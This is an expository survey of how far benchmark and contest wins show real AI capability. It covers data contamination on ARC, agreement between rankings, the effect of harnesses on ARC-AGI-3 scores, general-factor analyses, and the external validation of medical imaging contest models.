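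Their main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files use the numbers 0 to 9 to represent the colours in a grid. The model received only the numbers, in a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours. Yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and described 6 as magenta, both of which match ARC's colour code. Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material in its training data.

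This doesn't mean that the model had seen the private tasks. ARC Prize publishes training tasks so that entrants can practise, and the winners of its 2025 contest relied heavily on computer-generated training data. Knowing the colours is a sign of exposure to ARC, but it isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't determine whether developers trained on ARC intentionally or how much it raised scores.

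"Overfitting" is also an unusual word for what they describe. An overfitted model normally does worse on new examples, but these models do well across ARC puzzles as a whole, including private tasks they have not seen. It is doubtful that this shows they can learn unfamiliar things in general, because the puzzles were supposed to be unfamiliar and may not have been.

Chollet and colleagues responded by changing the format. In the third version of ARC, a system has to explore a game and work out its aim, and ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden to rule out memorisation. If the hidden games resemble the public ones too closely, a system could again score well largely by training on the public games.

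### High scores on new problems

Contamination cannot explain success on problems that did not exist when a model's training ended. Chollet and colleagues themselves cite gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's ICPC, a programming contest for university students. The system that outscored every contestant at the 2026 informatics olympiad also faced new problems. These results, along with the small drops in leading models' scores on GSM1k, make it implausible that the strongest systems get their high scores mainly from memorized answers.

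Chollet and colleagues do not dispute the results, but they think such systems are reliable only when their training data covers the subject well and a program can check their answers. Contest mathematics and programming meet both conditions, and there are decades of past problems to learn from. Human contestants also practise on past papers, and nobody considers their medals false. But a medal is better evidence of how an AI system will do at next year's olympiad than of how well it would maintain a company's private software, where there may be no comparable archive and often no reliable way to check the result automatically.

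## Whether rankings carry over to other tasks

A fresh test set contains new questions for the same task. Someone who picks a system because it won a contest often plans to use it for a different task and wants to know whether it would come first there too. Researchers study this by ranking the same systems on both tasks and comparing the rankings.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose five systems finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and C, A, B, D, E on another. Five systems form ten pairs. The tests agree about eight of them and disagree about two, because C loses to A and B on the first test but beats both on the second. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is

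τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the number of places d that each of the n systems moves. Here A and B move one place each and C moves two, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7.

Both measures are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The probability that two randomly chosen systems are in the same order on both tests is (1 + τ)/2, which is 80% in this example, even though a different system comes first on each test.

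When more systems are ranked, the correlation is even less informative about the order at the top. Suppose two tests rank 20 systems identically, except that one reverses the other's top three. They order only 3 of the 190 pairs differently, so τ is 0.97 and ρ is 0.99.

Correlations also shrink when the systems being compared have similar scores. Suppose the scores on two tests correlate at 0.9 across a whole field and scatter evenly around a straight line. Among a leading group whose scores on the first test are only a fifth as spread out as the field's, the correlation would be about 0.38. Two tests can therefore correlate strongly across a decade of models but weakly among this year's contenders.

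### From ImageNet to other images

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but differs from it in most other ways. Its categories are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet doesn't use, whereas 147 of ImageNet's categories are types of dog. A language model picked web images whose captions resembled the dictionary definition of each noun, and no person checked the labels.

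Salaudeen and Hardt trained six network designs from scratch on the new images, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and gave each the same amount of tuning. The designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on AlexNet by about the same relative amount as it had there. The best accuracy was around 50%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, partly because the labels were noisy. They argue that rankings matter more than scores here, because adding random labels to a benchmark lowers every model's accuracy without changing what the benchmark measures.

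Six designs would rank in the same order on both datasets by chance only once in 720 times, so the result is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet did not depend on its particular categories. But these were landmark designs that improved on one another by wide margins, and ImageNot, like ImageNet, consists of pictures from the web.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose images that people had collected for a practical purpose. They took 19 models already trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, and trained them further on six such datasets, tuning each model extensively. Across the full range, better ImageNet models tended to do better. Among models above 70% the relationship was much weaker:

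| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The narrower range would have lowered the correlations anyway, but it should not have flattened the slopes. The last column is therefore better evidence that progress on ImageNet brought little benefit on four of the tasks.

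An easy task could produce the same pattern, because all the models would score near the maximum. Fang and colleagues checked for this using Kaggle results. In the contest on diabetic eye disease, the winner scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images improved the researchers' own score by about 0.03. With larger images and extra data as well, a ResNet-50 network reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design, reached 0.890. The task therefore left room for improvement, but switching to a network that does better on ImageNet did not raise the score.

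Fang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were more encouraging because of where their images came from. They looked at 12 datasets often used to test transfer from ImageNet and found that all of them came from the web. A contest win on web photographs is therefore decent evidence of how well a model will do on other web photographs, but much weaker evidence of how well it will do on medical scans.

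### Commonsense tests

Language models' rankings can change even between tests that are supposed to measure the same ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or recognising an indirect request. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places, compared with the 7.7 expected if the rankings were unrelated. The top three models on a benchmark and on a task had about one model in common at best.

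Some of this movement is noise. The smallest task had only 31 examples, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 9 points. Results also varied widely by task. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task on false beliefs. Several benchmarks ranked models in roughly the opposite order from a task about what speakers imply, at least by one of the two scoring methods.

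Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether the benchmarks measured anything specific to common sense. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, this analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Benchmarks on social or physical reasoning also did not consistently predict the matching tasks better than the others. Cleaned-up versions of the benchmarks, with ambiguous questions removed or reworded, predicted the tasks no better than the originals.

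### Giving every model the same practice

Models may change places because their developers prepared them for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed much of this difference with a simple procedure:

1. Take a benchmark that comes with its own training examples.
2. Train every model on the same examples, trying three learning rates and keeping the version that does best on separate validation questions.
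3. Score the trained models on the test questions and rank them.
4. Start again from the original models for the next benchmark.

One study gave each of 61 models practice on each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 trained models. Without practice, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With practice, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

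The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and such a wide range makes it easier for rankings to agree. But it can't explain why agreement improved, because the same models were used both times. Practice doesn't seem to have created an artificial order either. Among models not trained to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text before practice also tended to rank higher after it (average τ 0.78). But the researchers had left out six benchmarks where training gave odd results, such as failing to help over a fifth of the models, so the procedure may work less well in general.

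Many benchmarks have no training examples, but the form of reinforcement learning that Wang and Heckel used on mathematics models needs only one solved example. It also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. The choice of example changed a model's accuracy on a third benchmark by less than 1%, compared with over 16% for the choice of dataset when they used ordinary training data.

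Equal practice could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a benchmark as a game between developers who decide how much to train for it. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test provably creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

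Ranking models after giving them equal training is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, but not to someone who will use it without further training. Many commercial models can't be ranked this way because their providers don't easily allow outsiders to train them.

### Agent leaderboards

An entry on an agent leaderboard combines a language model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and turns its output into actions. People often credit the model alone for the entry's score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this is justified, using 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses across nine benchmarks.

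They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. For a ranking of models on one benchmark with T tasks and H harnesses, it is

reliability = M / (M + A/T + B/H + R/(T × H)).

M is the variance in the models' general quality on the benchmark. A measures how much their relative strengths change from task to task, B measures how much they change from harness to harness, and R is the remaining noise. More tasks shrink A/T and R/(T × H) but not B/H. If M and B are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, even with unlimited tasks.

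Rankings of complete systems were highly reliable, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 across benchmarks. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest figure came from Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise that figure only to 0.153. A leaderboard can therefore reliably identify the best system but provide little evidence about which model would be best in another harness.

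Hardy and colleagues also produced an adjusted ranking, which estimates each model's quality after allowing for the harnesses, tasks and benchmarks it happened to get. They compared it with rankings on four outside benchmarks:

| Outside benchmark | Models in common | τ with plain average score | τ with adjusted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
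| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The average rose from 0.46 to 0.79. Three of the four comparisons involve very few models. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the adjustment increased the number of agreements from 10 to 14 out of the 15 pairs formed by six models. SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench are also closely related to tests among the original nine. Still, agreement improved on all four, which suggests that part of the apparent disagreement between agent benchmarks comes from uneven testing conditions.

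### Extracting a general factor

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a single underlying quantity may account for much of the variation in their scores. Psychologists call such a quantity a general factor, after a similar pattern in human intelligence tests. One way to extract it, principal component analysis, starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark:

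1. Rescale every column so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
3. Divide its variance by the number of benchmarks to get the share of all variation that it explains.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, and a first component that explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five of them. If each pair of k benchmarks correlates at r, the first component explains a share of the variation equal to (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k. Five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.82 would give 86%. The share therefore adds no new evidence to the correlations, and it is just as sensitive to the range of models.

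Larger studies give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found a share of 70% before practice and 86% after. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the share at about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks from 2023 or later.

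Researchers sometimes find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, so models that were better at comprehension still tended to be better at the others.

### One scale for many benchmarks

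Few models have taken the same tests, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although they had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

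score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o 1.77. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o.

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models and tests link them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks.

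Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against time horizons, which measure how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate drops below a set level. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data typically explained about 62%. This is good evidence that the combined scale carries information beyond the tests that went into it, but the models again cover a wide range. Epoch AI itself warns that tests spanning many years of releases correlate strongly because models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test.

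A model's overall score does not fully predict its results on individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The overall scores of the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of frontier progress, so these strengths and weaknesses could easily matter more than the overall score to someone choosing among them.

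### What the common factor might be

Correlated scores can arise without a general ability that carries over to any new task, so a high score on the common factor is not enough to show that a model has one.

Scale may explain why scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose a model's coding and medical scores share a contribution from training compute, with a standard deviation of 3, and each also has an independent contribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two scores then correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 across all models, but not at all among models with equal compute. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, found that the ability they estimated from test answers rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the first component in the train-before-test study also rose with compute. If scale is the main cause, the correlation is a reason to expect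 a much larger model to be better at most tasks, but it gives little help in choosing between rivals of similar size. But size isn't the whole explanation. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, report that some benchmarks depend on model size, while training after the initial stage can push scores on others in opposite directions.

Developers may also work on everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which each skill takes separate work and customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The analysis found a weak second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were good at operating computers and other agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and Epoch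 AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

The train-before-test results somewhat favour the deep view. If uneven preparation had produced the common factor, giving every model the same training should have weakened it, but its share of the variation rose. Because the models were trained separately for each benchmark, though, the experiment shows that some models learn many tasks better than others, not that they do well on a task without preparation.

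The result also depends on which tests are included. Suppose a collection has nine mathematics benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 with each other and one vision benchmark that is unrelated to them. The first component would explain 74% of the variation and contain nothing about vision. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75% factor partly as a sign that current benchmarks measure much the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* likewise attributes the conflicting numbers of factors to test collections that don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as broad coverage. The mix of subjects within a test can also affect the result. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), changing that mix significantly shifted models' ranks in more than half of the comparisons.

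All these studies describe general-purpose language models, but many contest winners are specialized systems. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which played go better than any human and could do nothing else. A network that outlines kidney tissue has no score on most of the tests behind the common factor, so the correlations between those tests give no reason to think its win on Kaggle carries over to other tasks. They give some reason to think so when a general-purpose model wins a mathematics contest, but less if its developer trained it specially for the contest, because that training can raise its mathematics score without raising the others.

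## What the winning system had: compute, software and human help

A contest entry includes a model, its harness, the computing power they run on and the work of the people who built the entry. A result can make the model look more or less capable than it is, depending on how much the other parts helped it or held it back. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 100% with another.

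### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The games belong to the third version of the ARC test, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps two sets of 55 hidden. It uses one, called semi-private, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and the other for the prize contest on Kaggle.

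A system scores well by learning a game in few moves. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²,

where "human moves" is roughly the median among testers who finished the level on their first try. The foundation limits the extra credit for beating the humans and gives later levels more weight. A system that needs twice as many moves as a human gets 25% for the level. If it finished every level but always needed three times as many, it would score about 11%, so a low score can mean slow learning as well as outright failure. The formula ignores thinking time and money.

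The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

When the test launched in March 2026, the official harness was deliberately minimal. Every model got the same short prompt, had no tools, and could see its own earlier replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%.

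### Two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol

That spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. It attributed their failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. This puzzled the company, because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what its staff found in the logs.

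GPT-5.6 Sol does much of its thinking in private messages that it writes before each reply. The official harness discarded those messages after every move and kept only a record of the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One view of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell there was room for about 42 views. In a long game, the model could no longer see its early experiments. If it repeated any, it used extra moves, which lowered its score.

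OpenAI ran the model again with two settings that its products use. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private messages, and "compaction" summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol got that score on the public games, while Opus 5 got its score on the official leaderboard, which uses hidden games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games (13.3%) than on the hidden ones (7.8%), so the comparison probably favors it. OpenAI's before-and-after comparison is sounder because it used the same model and games. It also weakens the earlier diagnosis, since some of what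 looked like bad reasoning in GPT-5.5 may have been lost memory, although the comparison covers only the newer model.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

By September, ARC Prize was running both kinds of harness itself. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

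| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The adapted harness scored higher and cost less at every effort level. With the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more thinking made little difference. ARC Prize tests each configuration only once, so the differences of about a point in that column mean little.

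Most of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC Prize's plain harness must come from a better model, since GPT-6 Astra had no adapter there either. GPT-6 Astra used about as many moves as people, but its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, more than 16 times what the human testers were paid. They received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which is at most about $21 per game.

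In results ARC Prize released in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, rather than Astra, had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Astra led Argon by 20.5 points on the Standard harness but only 2.5 with adapters. The gap narrowed partly because no score can exceed 100%. Even so, how much a better model raises the score depends on the harness, so no fixed share of a score can be credited to the model.

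### Which harness is fair

The foundation chose a bare harness to measure the model, not the skill of whoever wrote the software around it. A programmer who has seen the games can build a lot of knowledge of them into a harness. To show this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

Its other evidence is less convincing. Researchers built harnesses when they had access to only three of the games, and the foundation then tried them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither of these games was among the original three, so the Duke harness had helped with an unfamiliar one. The harness lets a model search its complete history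 of moves by writing code. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who developed it, later won first place in the 2026 contest's paper track with this approach.

OpenAI justifies the adapted harness by saying that it matches how the company trains its models and how customers use them. The human baseline gives another reason to use it. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to test people and machines by the same procedure, and the human testers remembered their reasoning from the previous move. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move puts the model at a disadvantage that the human testers didn't have.

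The Standard harness makes it easier to compare companies, and it still separates the leading models when their adapted scores are all near 100%. But giving every model the same interface does not guarantee equal treatment. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

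In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, who devised ARC, ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are open to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible because a company that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra will have those settings, so the adapted score better reflects what it would be buying. The Standard score measures something narrower, how well a model copes when it can keep only the notes it writes for itself.

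Scores from outside harnesses need more caution. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is for the 25 public games, while the 30% matches the model's official score on hidden ones. AVO adds lasting memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors, so its basic design did not come from the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other agents that scored 99% or more on the public games, one of them for $400. These are mostly self-reported results on games that anyone can study in advance, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would do on new games.

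### From 24% to 91% on the same hardware

The ARC Prize contests on Kaggle fix the computing power and leave the software to the entrants. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the limits for the 2025 contest, which used grid puzzles from the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A program had 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards to solve 240 unseen puzzles, an average of three minutes each. It had no internet access, so it could not use commercial models that run on their developers' servers.

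A team from NVIDIA won with 24.03%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, as Chollet and colleagues report. It used a small language model with 4 billion parameters and trained it further during the test on the examples that came with the puzzles. Outside the contest, systems that cost more to run scored higher. ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $30 per puzzle, 150 times the winner's cost. The hidden puzzles in those tests were not the same as the contest's, but the difference in scores is large, and the winning score was far below the limit of AI in 2025.

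In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), an account of another top entry, gives the same limits as the year before: four L4 GPUs and twelve hours. Faster machines therefore do not explain the rise. Contestants had much better open models to start from and had learned how to run large ones on small machines. Some of the gain could also be knowledge-dependent overfitting, if those models had trained on many ARC-style puzzles. The limits cover only the test itself, not the computing power developers had already used to train the open models.

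### Inside a top entry

Frieder's system used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The parameters would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Four L4 cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, and the system also needed room for several agents working at once. Frieder made the model fit by deleting some of its "experts", the specialised sub-networks of which it uses only a few at a time, and storing the rest at three bits per parameter. Even the full model would need only 66 gigabytes at three bits throughout. Rounding the parameters this roughly damages a model, so the compressed version was also trained to imitate the original's outputs.

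Speed was another problem, so Frieder rewrote parts of the software that runs the model. The new version could store old material in the computer's main memory and didn't have to reprocess the whole conversation after each tool use. A small additional model predicted the next words, which saved time because the large model can check several predictions at once.

The agents ran on the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the grid puzzles, several agents independently wrote and tested programs that turned one grid into another, and a "refiner" then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. For the games, each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, which it could consult when it could no longer see its earlier conversation. One chosen submission in each contest also used a version of the model trained further on records of the agents' work.

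On the public leaderboards, the best submissions scored 87.22 on the puzzles and 75.56 on the games. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component. A headline crediting Qwen with the scores would omit most of those choices. Someone would have to rerun the same system with a different model to find out how much Qwen contributed.

More engineering does not always improve a system's score. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56%, also led at the halfway stage in June. According to ARC Prize, the team found at that stage that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse, and it credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image. The entrant then in third place had built software to generate several possible moves and choose among them, but scored best with all of it switched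 off. Even a simple harness can require a lot of human testing, because someone has to discover which parts to leave out.

The Tufa Labs score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness, but this doesn't show that the open model in the winning entry is the better player. The contest used a different set of hidden games, and its entrants could design a harness for this kind of game, which the Standard harness does not allow. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

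### Two experts and a chatbot

Programs run without human help during an ARC contest's final test, but in most machine learning contests people work on their entry until the deadline, increasingly with a chatbot's help. In 2026 the KDD Cup, a yearly competition attached to a data-mining conference, joined with an advertising contest run by the Chinese company Tencent. Entrants had to predict whether someone who saw an advertisement would then act, for example by buying a product or downloading an app. A two-person team won the industrial track and $150,000, using no AI help except the chat page on DeepSeek's website. One of the winners wrote a widely shared post about winning this way, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) put DeepSeek in the headline of its report, *600万奖池尘埃落定，有人靠DeepSeek网页版拿下冠军*.

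The same report says that one of the winners ranked first in the world on Kaggle and the other had already won 15 contests in China. They would have been favourites whichever chatbot they used. DeepSeek's help alone cannot explain why they beat the rest of the 5,746 teams, because nearly all the contestants used AI tools and anyone could have opened the same web page. A tool that everyone has may raise the standard of the contest without deciding who wins. 机器之心 likewise concludes that the quality of the contestants' research ideas separated them.

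The winners' main idea was to change how the model searches a user's history. The organisers' example program based its search on a crude summary of the user and the advertisement. The winning model first computed how the user and the advertisement related, then used the result to search for relevant past behaviour. The rules banned ensembles, so the gain had to come from the design of a single model. The chatbot deserves much more credit if it proposed the central idea than if it only wrote code to the pair's instructions, and reading the chat logs could show which it did.

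The win shows that two experts could finish first with no assistant stronger than DeepSeek's chat page. It is not evidence that a beginner could have done the same, or that DeepSeek could have won alone. To measure the chatbot's contribution, an organiser could randomly assign AI help among teams with similar records and compare their scores.

### Before crediting the model

Someone who wants to credit a win to a model should be able to answer these questions:

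- Which version of the model ran, and did anyone train or compress it for the contest?
- What memory, tools and instructions did the harness provide, and had its designers seen similar tasks?
- How much hardware, time and money did the entry use per task, and how many attempts did it get?
- Which decisions did people make, both before the test and during it?
- Were the tasks hidden from the entrants, and who ran the test?
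- What does the same model score in a plain harness, and what does a rival model score in the winning one?

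## Prediction contests followed into practical use

A contest score can be checked by running the winning program on data from outside the contest or by trying to build the program into a service. Hospitals have done many of these checks because they can run a program on stored scans and compare its output with existing diagnoses.

### Mammograms from three places

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016–17 asked teams to estimate from breast X-rays how likely a woman was to be diagnosed with cancer within a year. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that the images came from a health system in Washington State and stayed behind a firewall, so teams submitted programs without seeing the data. The organisers ranked entries by AUC, the probability that a program gives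 a higher score to a randomly chosen examination with cancer than to one without. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

The best entry scored 0.858. The organisers then ran the top 20 entries on 166,578 examinations from Sweden. The same entry came first with 0.903, and the order of the 20 hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). The organisers think the Swedish scores were higher partly because women there wait longer between screenings, which may make cancers easier to detect. They also combined the leading teams' models into an ensemble, which scored 0.895 on the Washington data and 0.923 on the Swedish data.

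The ensemble did worse in a third test. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* (Hsu, Hippe and colleagues, 2022) reports results on 37,317 examinations from the University of California, Los Angeles. The ensemble's AUC was 0.852, and the 11 models inside it scored between 0.77 and 0.83. At the radiologists' false-alarm rate, the ensemble found 55% of the cancers, compared with 83% for the radiologists.

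Hsu and colleagues point to differences between the patients. Most women in the Washington and Swedish data were white, and few of the training images came from women who had already had breast cancer, whose surgical scars can look like tumours. A version of the ensemble that also used the radiologist's verdict matched the radiologists overall, but among women with a history of breast cancer it found only 60% of cancers, against the radiologists' 85%. But these women made up only about 6% of examinations, so they probably don't explain the whole drop. The Los Angeles images don't seem to have been much harder for radiologists to read. Radiologists there found slightly fewer cancers than those in Washington (83% against 86%) but raised fewer false alarms (7% against 9.5%). Much of the drop remains unexplained, and there was no sign of it in the good Swedish result.

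### Neck fractures

In 2022 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a Kaggle contest to detect broken vertebrae in CT scans of the neck. Hu, Patel and Ball (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, tested seven of the eight prize-winning models on a year of emergency scans from a Toronto trauma centre. They left out the second-placed model because they could not reproduce its contest score from the published code. The averages for the seven models were:

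| | Contest's private test set | Toronto, without contrast dye | Toronto, with contrast dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a fracture | 46% | 4% | 14% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fractures found | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Fracture-free scans cleared | 94% | 93% | 72% |
| Alarms that were correct | 93% | 35% | 42% |

The contest had excluded scans with contrast dye, which doctors inject to make blood vessels visible. In Toronto the models often mistook these vessels for fragments of bone. Many of the fractures they missed were in patients with worn or thinning bones.

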